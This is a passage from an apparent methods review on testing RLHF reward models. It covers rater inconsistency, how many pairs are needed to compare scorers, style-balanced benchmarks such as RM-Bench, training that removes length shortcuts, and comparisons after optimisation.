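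Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt and response were identical. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference to report. For example, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Because these cases were all inconsistent, they don't show that most ratings lack a preference behind them. PRISM participants also rated responses side by side, so a greeting's rating may have depended on the responses shown with it. A test based on preference pairs should therefore repeat the same choice between responses instead of repeating a rating.

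In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Part of this gap may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The reversals don't show which verdict was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve reward models.

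Rater errors in the same direction don't average out as the number of raters grows, and a reward model can learn them. Screening out inconsistent raters in advance would also be hard, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. Researchers can instead repeat some pairs and report each scorer's accuracy with and without the least consistent raters.

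### Score both rivals on the same pairs

When two scorers rank a pair the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 20% of pairs and the better one leads by 0.7 points, roughly the gap between Sharma and colleagues' 23 features and Anthropic's reward model. The better scorer is then right on only 51.75% of the disagreements, which is 10.35% of all pairs, and the other is right on the remaining 9.65% of all pairs.

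The number of pairs needed to detect this is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²

where d is the share of pairs on which the scorers disagree and g is the gap in accuracy. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that really exists. With d = 0.20 and g = 0.007, n is 32,000. A test on 1,000 pairs would detect the gap only about 8% of the time.

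| Gap in accuracy | Disagree on 10% of pairs | Disagree on 20% | Disagree on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 16,000 | 32,000 | 48,000 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |

If researchers tested the two scorers on separate sets of pairs, they would need about 65,000 pairs for each to detect the 0.7-point gap. Using the same pairs for both also saves labelling, because the scorers can rank pairs without labels. Researchers can run both on 32,000 unlabelled pairs and ask people to judge only the roughly 6,400 on which the scorers disagree. They would still need labels for a sample of the other pairs to estimate each scorer's overall accuracy.

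If a test is too small to detect a real difference, a non-significant result is weak evidence of a tie. Researchers who want to show a tie should decide in advance what gap they would consider negligible, then report a confidence interval for the difference. If the model and the rule disagree on 20% of pairs, a 95% interval of plus or minus one percentage point requires about 7,700 pairs. Pairs that share a prompt provide less information than the same number of independent pairs, because one difficult prompt can cause a scorer to get them all wrong.

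The measure should also be fixed in advance, because the result can depend on it. Wang, He and colleagues compared their reward model, which predicts how people's ratings of a response will be spread out, with a crude rule that predicts the same overall spread for every response. On ratings of correctness, the model did better than the rule by one measure of the distance between predicted and actual spreads, and slightly worse by the other two.

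### Examine the disagreements

A 51.75% win rate on the disagreements can hide a large difference in what the scorers have learned. The learned model might win 70% of the disagreements about refusals but 33.5% of an equal number about humour. Its overall lead would then depend on how many pairs of each kind the test happened to contain.

Further human judgements are especially useful for pairs on which the two scorers disagree. If people are evenly split on a pair, neither scorer can do much better than the other. If nearly everyone agrees, one scorer is making a clear mistake, and reading those pairs may reveal why. Agrawal and colleagues discovered in a similar way that their moral model lacked a human-versus-animal term. A search through many categories will turn up some patterns by chance, so any pattern needs a second test on new pairs.

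### Balance or reverse the cue

The simplest way to test for reliance on length is to split the test pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. Always picking the longer response gives 100% accuracy on the first group, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out, and 0% on the second. But the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the kinds of question they contain.

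Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, avoid this problem by rewriting the same responses in different styles. Their benchmark has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. In the general-knowledge part, for example, the incorrect response is a GPT-4o answer with factual errors added. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

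- **Easy:** the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the more elaborate style | 100% | about 50% | 0% | about 50% |
| Always prefers the plainer style | 0% | about 50% | 100% | about 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
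| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The test's design determines the results in the first two rows. The Skywork model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models tested in 2024, but it did worse than guessing on the Hard group. SOLAR did better on Hard than on Easy, which suggests a mild preference for plainer answers, so a high Hard score doesn't by itself show that a model ignores style.

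Newer reward models do much better. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Even with 100% on Easy and Normal, the model would need at least 78.4% on Hard to average this, so its scores must depend on much more than style. If the ceiling is 100%, it achieves 86% of the possible gain over a style-only scorer, compared with 40% for the 2024 leader.

*RewardBench 2* controls style less directly. Most of its 1,865 prompts are new questions from real users. In the part on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, which makes the correct one harder to pick out by general quality. Malik and colleagues also included responses from 20 models, because they found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

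Other cues remain, such as the length and formatting shortcuts that *UNMASK* found in the part about staying on topic. The same Skywork V2 model scored 98.4% on that part but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Its overall score was 84.1% in 2025, and *Skill-RM* reports 85.0% for its method in 2026. Random choice scores 25% on most parts, which is too weak a baseline for the parts with known shortcuts. As a further control, Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on reversed labels, and the worst of these scored 6.1%.

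### Training a reward model to ignore shortcuts

If a reward model relies on crude cues, developers can try to train that reliance away and see what happens to its accuracy. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise a reward model for using length, variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o's ratings of qualities such as flattery. Their training loss for a pair in which people preferred A to B is

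loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − λ₁K) + λ₂R

where σ is the logistic function. K measures how similar the two responses are on the cues, and is 1 when they are identical. Subtracting it makes the model learn a larger score difference for pairs that the cues can't separate. R adds up the squared correlations between the reward and each cue, so the second term directly penalises a reward that rises or falls with length. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

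The 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.8% on *RewardBench* (2024), compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model of the same size. On *RM-Bench*, it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the 2024 leader. Its Hard score of 46.9% was almost the same as the leader's 46.6%, and both were below chance.

This is surprising, because Ye and colleagues also report that their model's rewards had almost no correlation with length on *RM-Bench*. A model unaffected by length and formatting should have scored about the same on Easy and Hard, but this one scored 90.6% on Easy. This may be because the correlation pools responses to different prompts. The model could give a higher score to the longer of two responses to the same prompt but lower scores on topics that need long answers, and the two effects would cancel out. Ye and colleagues also don't include formatting among the cues they describe.

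In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training data instead. They estimated how giving each of 74,508 preference pairs more weight would affect a reward model's loss on the three *RM-Bench* groups. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to make it worse on Easy and better on Hard.

| Part of *RM-Bench* | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
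| General knowledge | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, while accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell by 1.4 points. On general knowledge, the retrained model did equally well whether style favoured the correct or the incorrect answer. A test that reported only average accuracy would have missed most of this change.

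The last row shows a drop on questions such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct response is a helpful answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. Helpful answers are often longer than refusals, so training against length also weakened the preference for helping. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal. They used *RM-Bench* to choose the weights and consulted *RewardBench 2* when setting the strength of the change, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test of the method.

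Adjusting for length after training can also help. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) removed an estimated length effect from the scores of 33 reward models, and nearly all improved on *RewardBench*. The largest drop was about one point.

### Test other groups of people

*RM-Bench* and *RewardBench 2* mainly measure whether a reward model recognises correct answers. *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for not testing whether reward models capture the preferences of different users. A claim that a model has learned human values needs that test too, because the model's lead over a crude rule may come from habits particular to one website or group of annotators.

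Researchers should fit the learned model and the crude rule on data from one group, then test both on other groups without refitting. They should also remeasure the ceiling for each group and report each group's results separately. An average could hide that a scorer gives a feature a weight with the wrong sign for one group, as with refusals on HH-RLHF and LMArena.

### Optimise against each scorer

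The last step is to train a chatbot with each scorer, or have each scorer pick the best of several responses (best-of-n sampling), and ask people to compare the results. Benchmark accuracy is not a reliable substitute for this comparison. Malik and colleagues found that scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling across 113 reward models. But when they used nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50% to 69% for reinforcement learning, the chatbot's average score on other tasks rose from 54.1 to between 59.5 and 60.7, with little relation to the reward models' accuracy.

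Three reward models built on a different version of Llama from the chatbot's had even higher benchmark scores, between 69% and 73%, but the chatbots trained on them reached only 54.5 to 56.4. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with results after training.

For a fair comparison, researchers should train the same starting chatbot with each scorer, using the same prompts and the same limit on how far the chatbot can drift from its starting behaviour. They should try several strengths of optimisation, since the scorers may differ only when optimisation is strong. They should also include a random reward as a control. People should then compare the responses without knowing which scorer produced them. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power takes about 780 independent judgements, and detecting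 one of 52% takes about 4,900.

Length can affect these judgements too. *reWordBench* (2025) controls for this by comparing only responses whose lengths differ by at most three tokens. Responses chosen by its more robust reward model, or written by models trained with it, won 52% to 58% of these comparisons, with an AI model as the judge. The length restriction left only 100 to 250 comparisons in each setting, so researchers who use it need to collect many more responses at the start.

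### Is a rule with expert features crude?

Critics can object that a rule isn't crude if experts chose its features or a powerful language model rated them, as GPT-4 did for the 23 features. If such a rule ties with the reward model, that doesn't show that recognising a good answer is easy. But the comparison is still a fair test of the narrower claim that the reward model learned how people trade one quality against another, because the features don't determine how to weigh those qualities.

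Researchers can separate a learned model from a crude rule by building four baselines. Two use features that a simple program can compute, such as length and word overlap with the prompt, and two use ratings from a capable model. In each pair, one weights its inputs equally and the other fits the weights to human choices. The difference in performance between equal and fitted weights shows how much the baseline learned about trade-offs from those choices, and the difference between simple features and ratings shows how much the rater contributed. Ideally, the same language model should supply the ratings and form the basis of the reward model, as in Go and colleagues' experiment.

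### Do balanced tests punish cues that people value?

If people prefer longer answers because those answers explain more, a reward model that favours length has learned something true about them, and a balanced test could penalise it unfairly. This is a minor concern for *RM-Bench*, where the labels mostly depend on correctness or safety and making a wrong answer longer doesn't make it right. It matters more for preference data. In Wang, Donoway and Murfet's experiment, the drop on harmless requests shows that removing a cue can remove part of what people want. The features that Ye and colleagues discouraged their model from using even included GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity.

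A balanced test shows whether a model can do without a cue such as length, but it doesn't show whether the model should ignore that cue. Researchers should therefore also report accuracy on ordinary pairs, where using a cue that people value still improves the model's score. They can also test whether people value length itself by showing them two versions of an answer with the same content, one concise and one padded. If people choose the concise version but usually prefer longer answers elsewhere, they probably value the extra information that longer answers tend to contain rather than the length.
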